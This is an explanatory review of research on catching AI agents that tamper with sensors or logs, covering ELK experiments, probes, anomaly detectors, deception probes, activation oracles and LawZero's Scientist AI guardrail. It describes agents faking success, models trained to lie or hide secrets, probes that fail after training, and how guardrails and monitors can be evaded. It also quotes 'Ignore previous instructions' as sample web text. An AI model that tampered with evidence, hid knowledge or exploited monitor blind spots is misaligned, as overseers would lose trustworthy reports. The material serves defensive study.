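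The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, which makes it a small version of the predictor in a factored evaluator. They then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones. Experiments of this kind usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A detector near 0 separates the cases well but ranks them backwards.

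The table gives the AUROC for predicting individual measurements, along with the results for spotting fakes.

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Predicting measurements | Spotting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Shine, hardness, description | Is the diamond in the vault? | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's three checks | Did it make the money? | 0.92 | Best technique far from perfect |
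| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Did one particular condition trigger the edits? | 0.84 | Above the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Computer functions | 5 to 10 test cases | Is the function correct? | 0.77 | Nothing clearly beat the baselines |

The most useful technique relies on measurements that disagree. If the description includes "Diamond" but the hardness reading is too low, somebody may have tampered unsuccessfully. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such cases from the predictor's internal computation, hoping that it would also recognise successful tampering. This worked best on the stories and beat the baselines on the edited texts.

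When the researchers trained just a final classifier, using only the verified stories, its AUROC was well below 0.5, so it tended to score the fakes higher. Features that indicated success in the simple stories apparently indicated the opposite in the complicated ones.

The function dataset is the most realistic. In one example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number, and it passes its tests because they only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Even a detector trained on the true answers did poorly on this dataset, so the models probably hadn't worked out which functions were correct. In that case, no elicitation method could have gotten that information from them.

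It is unclear how good the diamond results are, because the main text reports that every technique fell well short of a detector trained on the truth, while a summary table shows four of them close to it. The researchers wrote the tampering into fixed examples, so no AI system learned to tamper in these experiments. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the truth.

### Reading a model's internal state

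A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, writes the score as

score = (w · h) / κ + b

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, κ a fixed scale and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)), where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A score of 2 costs 0.13 if the text is a falsehood and 2.13 if it isn't, so training pushes the scores of true and false examples apart. The language model itself doesn't change. Because a linear probe does so little computation of its own, an accurate one suggests that the model had already worked out the fact.

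Mallen and colleagues used probes on 96 "quirky" models, made by training eight language models on 12 sets of questions. If a question mentions Alice, the model answers correctly. If it mentions Bob, the model makes a systematic mistake. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 24 + 31 = 65.

The researchers trained each probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, because a builder may be able to check a reporter only on easy cases but need it on hard ones. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe trained on them could learn either which answer is true or which answer the model is about to give. The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator is ambiguous in the same way.

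Probes of the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes of later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as accurate on the training questions as the best one. They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own contexts. On the hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. The share recovered varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a review was positive.

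Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that don't need labels. One of them looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. On one model, it also stopped working when the wording of the questions varied. Labels on easy cases are therefore worth collecting, even though they don't determine which probe training will produce.

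This is encouraging evidence that a model can still represent the truth after being trained to say something else. But the researchers added Bob's mistakes with a short round of extra training, and the mistakes follow simple rules. A predictor that learned about sensor tampering during its main training might represent it in a less accessible way. The quirky models also answer questions instead of forecasting sensor readings.

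### Normal forecasts with abnormal causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to look for tampering without translating the predictor's state. A forecast usually shows the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there. If a plan puts a picture in front of the camera, the forecast looks the same, but the predictor should reach it by a different computation. A detector learns the pattern of computation in trusted cases, without needing examples of tampering, and flags any forecast whose computation departs from that pattern.

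Mallen and colleagues built a simple version. They collected the probe readings from every layer for Alice's easy questions and calculated how far each new set of readings, x, was from normal:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

μ is the average set of readings, and Σ describes how the readings vary together. With a single reading, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If two readings normally rise and fall together, a case where one is high and the other low gets a large distance, even if each is ordinary on its own. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

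In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, an AI research group, suspected that detectors had partly been responding to the names Alice and Bob. They replaced each with 16 names and tested the detectors on held-out names. With one type of detector and one model, accuracy improved only on modular addition and fell sharply on many other tasks.

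The table shows the average AUROC across the researchers' detectors on some of the tasks. The last column matters because a detector can't find a quirk that the model didn't learn.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| City hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
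| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

Llama's results on hemispheres and science questions are therefore not evidence against the method. Its result on population is ambiguous because the correct answers in the trusted and test questions were almost entirely different. The method did fail on sentiment, which was hard for both models. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, but that the technique may suit low-stakes uses.

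The detectors flagged Bob's cases about as well when his answer was right as when it was wrong. For Mistral, the best detector trained only on trusted data had an AUROC of 0.86 when the two characters agreed and 0.84 when they disagreed. An alarm from a guardrail built on these detectors therefore means that something unusual happened, but not necessarily that the forecast is misleading. Many of the detectors also made nearly the same distinctions. Scores from two detectors that read activations correlated at 0.97, so using both adds little. Detectors that estimate the effect of changing parts of the computation were more independent, but simply combining them with the others didn't improve accuracy.

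### Probes for lies

Much of the newer work looks for deception by chatbots, which differs from getting a predictor to report what the forum LessWrong calls "off-screen events". A lying chatbot represents one thing and says another, but a predictor that forecasts a tampered video says nothing false, so a probe that has learned to recognise an intention to deceive might find nothing. A predictor could lie if it preferred some outcomes to others. Scientist AI tries to prevent this with consequence invariance, the requirement that a prediction not depend on its own effects.

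Deception probes also have trouble with lies that differ from the ones in their training data. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers reported AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 in a 2025 experiment on strategic deception absent from the probe's training data. In later work, the average across four models was 0.376 after a type of reinforcement learning, even though that training never targeted the probe. Some models did much worse than others (standard deviation 0.261).

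The paper's experiments help explain such failures. When a model answers truthfully in all of a probe's training examples, the truth and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe can learn to detect either. Probes fitted only to such examples scored near zero at the final layer when the model lied, because they ranked its answers backwards. Probes fitted to a mixture of honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000 at the same layer, including on a model that had learned to lie for reward. The layer therefore contained information about the truth, and the training examples determined whether the probe detected it.

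*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about writing style. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, ordinary training produced fragile probes that seemed to get worse as the models grew. When the training data included more styles, the average AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979–0.983 for the 4-billion and 27-billion models. However, training on more styles may not help probes detect more kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, and only 8 of them were among the three best at detecting their own kind. It tested them on conversations and question answering, but not on agents that plan and use tools.

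*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) studies predictors directly by training probes to recover the true state of a simulator, one variable at a time, from a world model's internal state. It reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled values, so 100% means the probe did no better than the control. A builder with a simulated environment could copy this design to check whether a predictor tracks the facts that matter. To test for sensor tampering, the builder would also have to run the probes on episodes in which the simulator's sensors give false readings.

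### Models with secrets

A model that uses a fact without stating it resembles the SmartVault predictor more than a model that lies does. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word it must not say, then recovered the word both by talking to the model and by reading its activations. They then studied three kinds of secret-keeping model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One hints at a forbidden word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, and refuses to reveal it. The third has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it.

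For each secret, a smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess it. The most effective technique needed no access to the models' activations. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor then guessed the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but rarely the forbidden word. Tools that read activations helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without the secret appearing in its activations.

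This obstacle should matter less for a predictor, which has to account for the tampering to forecast correctly. The auditors knew what kind of secret they were looking for, and a builder would usually also know which facts to ask about, such as whether a file still exists.

Experimenters who put a fact into a model can easily make it more visible than a fact the model learned on its own. This problem applies to many experiments of this type, and it affected an earlier draft. The researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model on little except the secrets, so the models' activations leaned towards the secret even in unrelated text. This made reading the activations look unrealistically effective. For the current version, they used at least ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

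*MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. A builder would also need to know how often such a method falsely detects knowledge that a model doesn't have.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It is the closest working equivalent of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. The training tasks were answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took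 about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The researchers then tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' models with secrets, although the oracles had never seen activations from models with extra training. The oracles identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best previous method that reads activations, and the forbidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. Another test used models taught invented facts about imaginary people. Given only a person's name, the oracles for openly available models recovered facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

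These results show that an oracle can report facts that appear nowhere in the text, as a judge needs it to do. But an oracle that is right 21% of the time is too unreliable to justify running an irreversible command. Karvonen and colleagues also observe that their oracle often guesses wrong and was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that about half of some oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy: sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough.

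*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles that have had further training can also have blind spots for particular concepts. A blind spot about cameras would be much worse for a judge than an average error rate suggests.

Oracles are also limited by their training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe in which 37.5% of the examples are about the user, 37.5% predict nearby text, and the rest predict the model's replies and reasoning. None of these categories covers events that a sensor failed to record. An oracle trained this way might describe what the predictor expects the log to contain, when the judge needs to know what the agent will have done.

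### Training a model to confess

A builder can train a model to report what it knows, instead of examining it from the outside. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model and aims to give that persona access to the model's internal states. The paper cites evidence that models explain their own computation better than other models can.

Without such training, models may report their internal states poorly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) changed the activations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had happened. None could distinguish a real change from a sham one, though a linear probe detected the change well above chance in the two models where the researchers had calibrated its size. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, including for changes in directions it hadn't seen in training. Training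 can therefore connect what a model represents to what it reports, but the researchers knew the correct answer every time in this experiment.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically with diagrams of cause and effect. It shows that in certain circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback in training. This result depends on the feedback being correct, so it doesn't cover tampering that fools the people giving it.

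*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to go beyond the best available feedback. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, includes that quality in the input, and then asks for the behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model has learned what better oversight would reward and can extrapolate to the ideal. In the vault example, however, the model could instead extrapolate to an observer who checks every known weakness in the camera but misses an unknown one.

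Confession also suits the policy better than the predictor, because only the policy has acted. If an agent rewrites a log and a predictor forecasts the rewritten log, the builder has to train the predictor to volunteer facts about the agent's action rather than admit its own.

### What a builder can do now

None of these methods is reliable enough to certify that a good forecast is true, but several can help catch a bad one. Mallen and colleagues argue that a method is useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.

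The easiest way to get evidence that fails in different ways is to add another measurement. Suppose an agent has to back up a database and then delete the original. The backup log, the file size and a trial restore on another machine each provide evidence that the backup worked. If tampering succeeded against each check 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed against all three once in a thousand attempts. But an agent that controls the backup software could fake both the log and the file size with one change, much as the diamond programs replaced several functions at once. The restore is more useful than the other two checks combined if it runs under an account the agent can't access.

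A builder should keep every case in which the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues' best technique used such cases as training examples, and real disagreements will be more varied than invented ones. The technique relies on some tampering failing visibly, so it won't help against an agent whose tampering always succeeds.

The builder should also save the predictor's activations with each forecast, because the truth sometimes comes out later. A failed restore in March can show that a forecast in January was misleading, and the builder can then test every probe and anomaly detector on the saved activations. The probes need both honest and misleading examples, which the builder could provide by adding staged cases where the log is false. Investigators could also examine a random sample of ordinary approvals. If they look closely at 300 approved actions and find no tampering, the true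 rate is probably below 1%, at least for tampering they can recognise.

Finally, the builder has to decide what happens when the signals conflict. Suppose one action in 1,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 90% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of honest actions. In 10,000 actions, it would flag nine cases of tampering and about 500 honest actions, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Refusing every flagged action would block those 500 honest ones, and people who review hundreds of false alarms may stop reading them. In the database example, the guardrail could let the backup run despite an alarm and refuse only the deletion until the trial restore succeeds. If the alarm is false, the company pays to store an extra copy for a day.

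## Scientist AI and its predictor without goals

Probes, oracles and confession training all start from an already trained model. Scientist AI is a proposal to train the predictor from the start to answer questions about the world without having goals that could distort its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montréal in June 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and an argument for its safety. The paper contains definitions, informal arguments and a theorem, but no experiments.

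The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030, with a probability of 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next.

Bengio and colleagues blame unwanted goals on the way developers train today's models. People write to persuade, sell or protect themselves, so a model that learns to continue their text may pick up the same drives. RLHF then rewards replies that please human raters. The result is "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A predictor with such goals might underestimate the harm of actions that served them, which would make it unreliable as a guardrail.

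Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a combination of available actions, preferences about outcomes, and intelligence. They want a predictor with plenty of intelligence, few available actions and almost no preferences. Small choices in training can create a preference in their sense. For example, a classifier that learns from ordinary observations has no preferences, but counting one class double during training gives it one.

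### Keeping claims apart from facts

The design starts by rewriting the training data, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. It treats direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

| Source text | Record used in training |
|---|---|
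| A program's confirmed output | The output, as a fact |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", in a Flat Earth Society FAQ | The FAQ stated this in 2025 |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" |
| "Ignore previous instructions", on a web page | Somebody wrote this on that page |

Each record is of someone making a claim, so it is true even when the claim is false. The predictor treats the claim's truth as a latent variable, to which it has to give a probability. Whenever a record shows someone asserting x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion.

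Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that a software patch is safe, and an independent tester then calls it safe. If the tester says this of 90% of safe patches and 30% of unsafe ones, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A second such tester who also called it safe would raise the chance to 90%. The vendor's marketing department would call the patch safe whether or not it was, so its statements alone would leave the chance at 50%, however often it repeated them. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about a web flooded with text calling the Earth flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on rewritten data would learn more about the people making it.

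Nobody has finished a program that does the rewriting. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve and have it treat ordinary sources as communication acts by default. That leaves few facts outside mathematics and science, so the predictor might answer factual questions badly in other fields. They reply that the predictor gets practice from every recorded claim, because it must estimate whether the claim is true. They also expect it to favor real facts as explanations, since one fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can account for statements by many people in many contexts. They present both expectations as assumptions for researchers to test.

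### Training toward the posterior

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from combining initial beliefs with evidence. The initial beliefs, or prior, cover causal models, which are programs describing how each fact depends on others, and they favour shorter programs. With a fixed dataset D of rewritten records, the target for a statement y in context x is

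P(y | x, D)

The training objective must reach zero only when the predictor matches this target on every question. Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a particular objective. Nobody can calculate the target exactly for a dataset of this size, so any real predictor will only approximate it.

The predictor can answer a question directly or use a second model, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might be relevant. If the question is whether a trial restore of a database will succeed, the Explainer might propose "the backup file is complete". Suppose the predictor assigns that statement a probability of 80%, and estimates that the restore would succeed 95% of the time with a complete file and 5% of the time otherwise. The answer is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%. A reviewer can read the statement and dispute the 80%. The Explainer needn't be trustworthy, because the predictor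 assigns the probability to every statement the Explainer proposes.

Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects it would have. An honest answer can still be wrong. The predictors described earlier began as language models, but this one has to start from random parameter values, because the guarantees assume that it has learned only from rewritten data.

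### Consequence invariance

A forecaster who can affect the result can easily be accurate by making the prediction come true. LawZero's example is a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor's answers can also affect the result, because people act on them. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, it would reward forecasts that caused the outcomes they predicted.

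Under consequence invariance, the objective, the updates, and the choice of which saved version to keep may depend on the fixed dataset and the prior, but never on the effects of the released predictions. An organisation would break this rule if it tried two versions on customers and kept the one whose customers did better, or if it simulated the effects of an answer during training and rewarded the effects it preferred. If a failed restore in March contradicts a forecast from January, the organisation can add the failure to the dataset for a later training run, but it can't use the failure to choose between versions of the current predictor.

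The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, as a guardrail must. It is trained on questions of the form "if the system released the answer q, how likely would y be?", with the release treated as imposed from outside. A doctor's prescription for a strong drug is evidence that the patient was already ill, but a prescription decided by a coin toss is not. Likewise, an imposed answer can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

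Some questions have several answers that would each come true if released. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast of a bank failure below 30%, leaving the bank with a 5% chance of failing, but withdraw their money at any higher forecast, raising the chance to 80%. Forecasts of 5% and 80% would then both be accurate. The predictor reports what would follow from each answer, and the scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor, chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit. The rule might be to release the answer with less predicted harm, which here is 5%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies such questions, observes that this design moves the choice between consistent answers from the predictor to the scaffold rather than removing it. Fornasiere and colleagues add that accurately predicting what would follow if the system released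 a given answer is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat the relabelled versions identically. In their example, the predictor releases a probability between 25% and 75%, and a marker on a number line moves one step right with that probability. Left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 60% at +3 must give 40% at −3. Steering the marker to +5 from everywhere would require forecasts above 50% at both points, which would break this rule.

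But the rule allows 40% at +3 and 60% at −3, which steers the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only goals that have an equivalent alternative. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour. They expect any half-trained predictor to have lopsided errors that break the symmetry, so they require symmetry of the training process, not of the predictor.

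### Withholding answers that raise the risk

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if it released the answer and how likely if it withheld it. It compares the two on a log-odds scale:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

rise in risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

If the rise reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "no prediction". It counts a negative rise as zero.

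Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.1% if it doesn't. The log-odds are −4.60 and −6.91, so releasing the answer raises them by about 2.3, making the odds of harm about ten times higher. The scaffold would withhold the answer at a threshold of 2 and release it at a threshold of 2.5.

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in probability | Rise in log-odds |
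|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 2.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0009 points | 2.30 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point | 0.11 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would block a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 but allow a rise from 30% to 40%. That makes sense for catastrophes, where even a tiny probability matters and a tenfold increase is a warning sign. It works poorly for harms that are already common, so a builder who cares about those could also limit the absolute rise in probability.

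LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list. Because of that risk, the scaffold withholds the 55% estimate, even though nothing was wrong with it.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer or action is safe. This is usually reasonable when the system is answering a question, but an agent that stops halfway through repairing a server may leave it offline. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

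Risk can also add up across releases that each pass on their own. If 20 releases each raised the log-odds by 0.2 and these increases added together, a 0.1% risk would become 5.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another threshold for the total increase over the whole deployment, but they leave open how to divide it among individual releases.

### Where people make the value judgement

In this design, people act as the judge, rather than a separate model. They describe the harm and set the thresholds in advance, and Bengio and colleagues call both choices normative. The predictor then estimates how likely the described harm is.

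The harm is a single event that either happens or doesn't. If the description covers both a death and a lost password, the guardrail applies the same threshold to both, so a builder who wants to be stricter about deaths would need to give them their own description and a lower threshold. The guardrail also ignores any harm the description omits, so an agent could read a patient's records without permission and pass a guardrail whose description covers only lost data.

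Bengio and colleagues admit that a description of harm good enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect one will do here because, they say, it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, though it also has some effect on training, which they require to give enough weight to questions about the chosen harm. The predictor also has to interpret the description. If "severe distress" could reasonably cover what an action would cause, the predictor is supposed to count that reading in its estimate, which makes the guardrail more cautious when the description is vague.

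A lower limit on total harm is stricter, but more predictors then count as dangerous, which can weaken the safety bound. When asked at a conference who would define right and wrong, Bengio said it should be a social choice, ideally in a democracy, with people setting the red lines. A sentence such as "torture is wrong" enters the predictor's data as a record that somebody said it. The predictor can estimate whether an action would break a moral principle, but it can't supply the values. LawZero says that the training "does not thereby produce a saint", and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor would converge on moral truth.

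### The argument for the safety bound

Even with the right target, training might end with a predictor that is still dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous, whether or not it intends harm, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment, compared with withholding every answer.

They argue that a serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful messages to each user, or 10,000 errors in total, all in the same direction. If 1% of otherwise similar predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

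The theorem groups predictors by how far their answers are from the target overall, and bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C. Training never uses information about what released predictions cause, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, through some other feature they share.

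The proof is only a few lines long, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is not evidence that R is small, because real errors often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a group consistently underrate the harm of flattery. If the chatbot does its damage through flattery, these predictors would approve all 10,000 messages, and R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They note in an appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors barely affect the training objective.

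Neither R nor C can be computed directly. Researchers could train many predictors, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar objective values. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The same paper has a simpler result that does not rely on the assumption about C. If training reaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system is safe too. This result does not cover a predictor released before training reaches the posterior.

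LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that the design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Within the theory, this follows because the design uses one target for both. The theory doesn't show that a predictor trained this way would be as accurate as one trained by other methods on the same budget.

### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers one danger, a predictor that has hidden goals or behaves as if it did. Bengio and colleagues exclude much that someone building a guardrail would have to handle. The examples here are invented.

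| Left out | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computation | The predictor underrates one unusual command |
| Misuse | An operator uses accurate forecasts to plan a theft |
| Hazards the data don't reveal | An agent exploits a flaw that nobody has recorded |
| A finished method for rewriting the data | A false log entry goes into the dataset as a fact |
| Hostile questions, or a dataset built to mislead | An agent words its plan to get a low estimate |
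| Agents built around the predictor, or several predictors interacting | Two guardrails each rely on the other's approval |

The exclusion of unrevealed hazards is more fundamental than the others, because the theorem defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no evidence that an action is harmful, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will approve it and still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to recognise the relevant hazards.

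### Withholding knowledge without lying

Scientist AI is also meant to work without a complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggests thinking of the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown, according to whether its probability is near 1, near 0 or in between. It learns from statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems, and has to generalise to others that follow from the evidence. Bengio says that, at worst, the predictor has worked out that a statement is true but still answers "unknown", and that people can trust its confident answers. A guardrail that refuses any action whose safety is unknown could then be safe without extracting everything the predictor represents.

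A claim that an action will cause harm is neither true nor false yet, so Bengio instead uses claims about the posterior probability of harm. "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine that probability. A builder who knows that the predictor's estimates are within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior could take an estimate below 0.8% to show that the posterior probability is below 1%.

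The 2026 paper makes precise the claim that the predictor won't lie with confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, a confident error is a prediction above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues show that if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, such errors become vanishingly rare among those questions as training continues. After any finite amount of training, some confident errors may remain, and a policy that tries many plans could find them.

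This is a promise that the predictor will agree with the posterior, not that it will report everything in its internal computation. Bengio says he isn't solving the full problem, and the 2026 paper describes it as only partially mitigated. The paper relies on the Explainer to put the reasons for an answer into words, so that a hidden plan would have to appear in an explanation or cause errors that the training objective penalises. The paper acknowledges that some internal facts might never reach the Explainer.

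### A test with the tampered camera

The SmartVault example shows how far the promise can be relied on. Plan A loses the diamond 10% of the time. Plan B, which tampers with the camera, loses it 90% of the time, but the camera still shows it 99% of the time. Suppose the specified harm is the theft of the diamond, the threshold is 2, and the guardrail falls back on plan A if it blocks plan B.

| Predicted chance of theft under plan B | Rise in log-odds over plan A | Result |
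|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.39 | Blocked |
| 50% | 2.20 | Blocked |
| 30% | 1.35 | Runs |
| 1% | 0 | Runs |

A prediction of 90% reveals the theft. A prediction of 50% does not reveal what the predictor may have worked out, but the guardrail still blocks the plan, as Bengio intends. A prediction of 30% is also uncertain, but the plan runs because the log-odds rule depends only on how much worse plan B is than the fallback. A builder would have to add a separate rule to block plans whenever the predictor is unsure.

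Bengio's claim is meant to rule out a confident answer of 1%, but whether it does depends on how the rewriting program records footage. If a past recording becomes "camera 3 recorded an image of a diamond at noon", the record is true whatever happened in the vault, and the diamond's real location is a latent variable. If it becomes "the diamond was in the vault at noon", the predictor learns to equate footage of a diamond with the presence of one. The posterior probability of theft would then itself be about 1%, and the predictor would be honest by the paper's definition but wrong. Bengio and colleagues classify direct measurements as facts, and one of LawZero's examples of a factual statement is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which people know only from thermometers. For an evaluator that has to catch sensor tampering, every measurement should enter the data as the reading of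 a particular instrument.

Footage, inventories and police reports are all evidence of where the diamond was, and sometimes an inventory reveals a theft that the camera missed. Such cases teach the predictor that "the diamond is there" and "people looking at the footage would think it is there" can differ. But for a kind of tampering that nobody has ever discovered, both meanings explain every record equally well, however careful the records are. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

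Bengio and colleagues answer that the same words appear in paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, so a single ordinary meaning that fits all of them should compress the data better than a strange one that needs special treatment in some contexts. Christiano and colleagues' objection that the honest translation may be the longer one applies here too. The 2026 paper assumes that the words keep their ordinary meaning. At the conference, Bengio said he had arguments against a drift in meaning but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested checking the predictor's understanding of words against that of an ordinary language model. Such a check would work best on situations that people already understand, so it would be weakest for undiscovered tampering. The design therefore leaves part of the original problem open, because "the diamond is there" might not keep its meaning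 where nobody can check.

### Objections and outside criticism

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that accurate prediction might require acting in the world, by running experiments or using tools. They say the scaffold can search, call databases and run code, as long as the results enter the predictor only as context for the current question and don't train it to steer anything. New documents have to go through the same rewriting before they enter the predictor.

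Another objection is that the best explanation of the data might involve a hidden schemer, and the predictor would then behave like one. They answer that a posterior can include a hypothesis about a malicious agent without being an agent. If the evidence supported that hypothesis, the predictor's estimates of harm should rise, and the hypothesis should appear in its explanations.

Outside criticism mostly concerns earlier versions of the plan. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. One reply says that a system that takes no actions would only index human knowledge. Another says that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another.

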